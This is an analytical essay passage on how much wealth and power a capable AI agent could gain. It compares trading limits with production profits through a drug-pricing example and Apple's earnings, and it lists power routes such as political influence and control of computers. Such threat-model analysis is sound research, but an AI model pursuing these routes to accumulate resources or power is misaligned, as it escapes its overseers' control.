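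Barak and Edelman's prediction fits the 2026 record fairly well. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures, and anyone can check a proof without waiting years for results. Models also did poorly at betting on a soccer season in KellyBench, which fits the prediction but is weak evidence for a permanent limit, because many of the losses came from plain mistakes rather than chaos.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy, a small advantage can be worth a lot of money, as it was for Medallion. Their doubts about persuasion matter less for an agent that changes companies, since it can often offer people something in their interest, such as a higher share price or a better product.

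### Profits without a losing side

An agent can avoid most of the limits on trading by producing things. Suppose it designs a drug that costs $200 a year to make and is worth $2,000 a year to each of a million patients. If it charges $1,200, it earns a profit of $1 billion a year and each patient is $800 better off. Because the patients also gain, they have no reason to stop buying when they learn that the seller is more intelligent than they are. A trader with an edge, by contrast, needs someone to accept a bad price.

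If the agent built the company itself, it would also keep all the value it added, without having to buy out shareholders who expect the price to rise. It could test several possible drugs and sell the one that works, without having to forecast which one will.

Production can be far more profitable than trading. Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, more than the rough estimate of $100 billion for an agent that took over most of the world's profitable trading. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, more than a thousand times that estimate. We can therefore infer very little from a limit on trading profits about how rich a capable agent could become, and even less about its power, which might come from scientific discoveries, political influence or control of computers.

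Production couldn't sustain growth of 2% a day for long either. Factories take time to build, drug trials take years, competitors copy successful products, and customers can spend only what they have.
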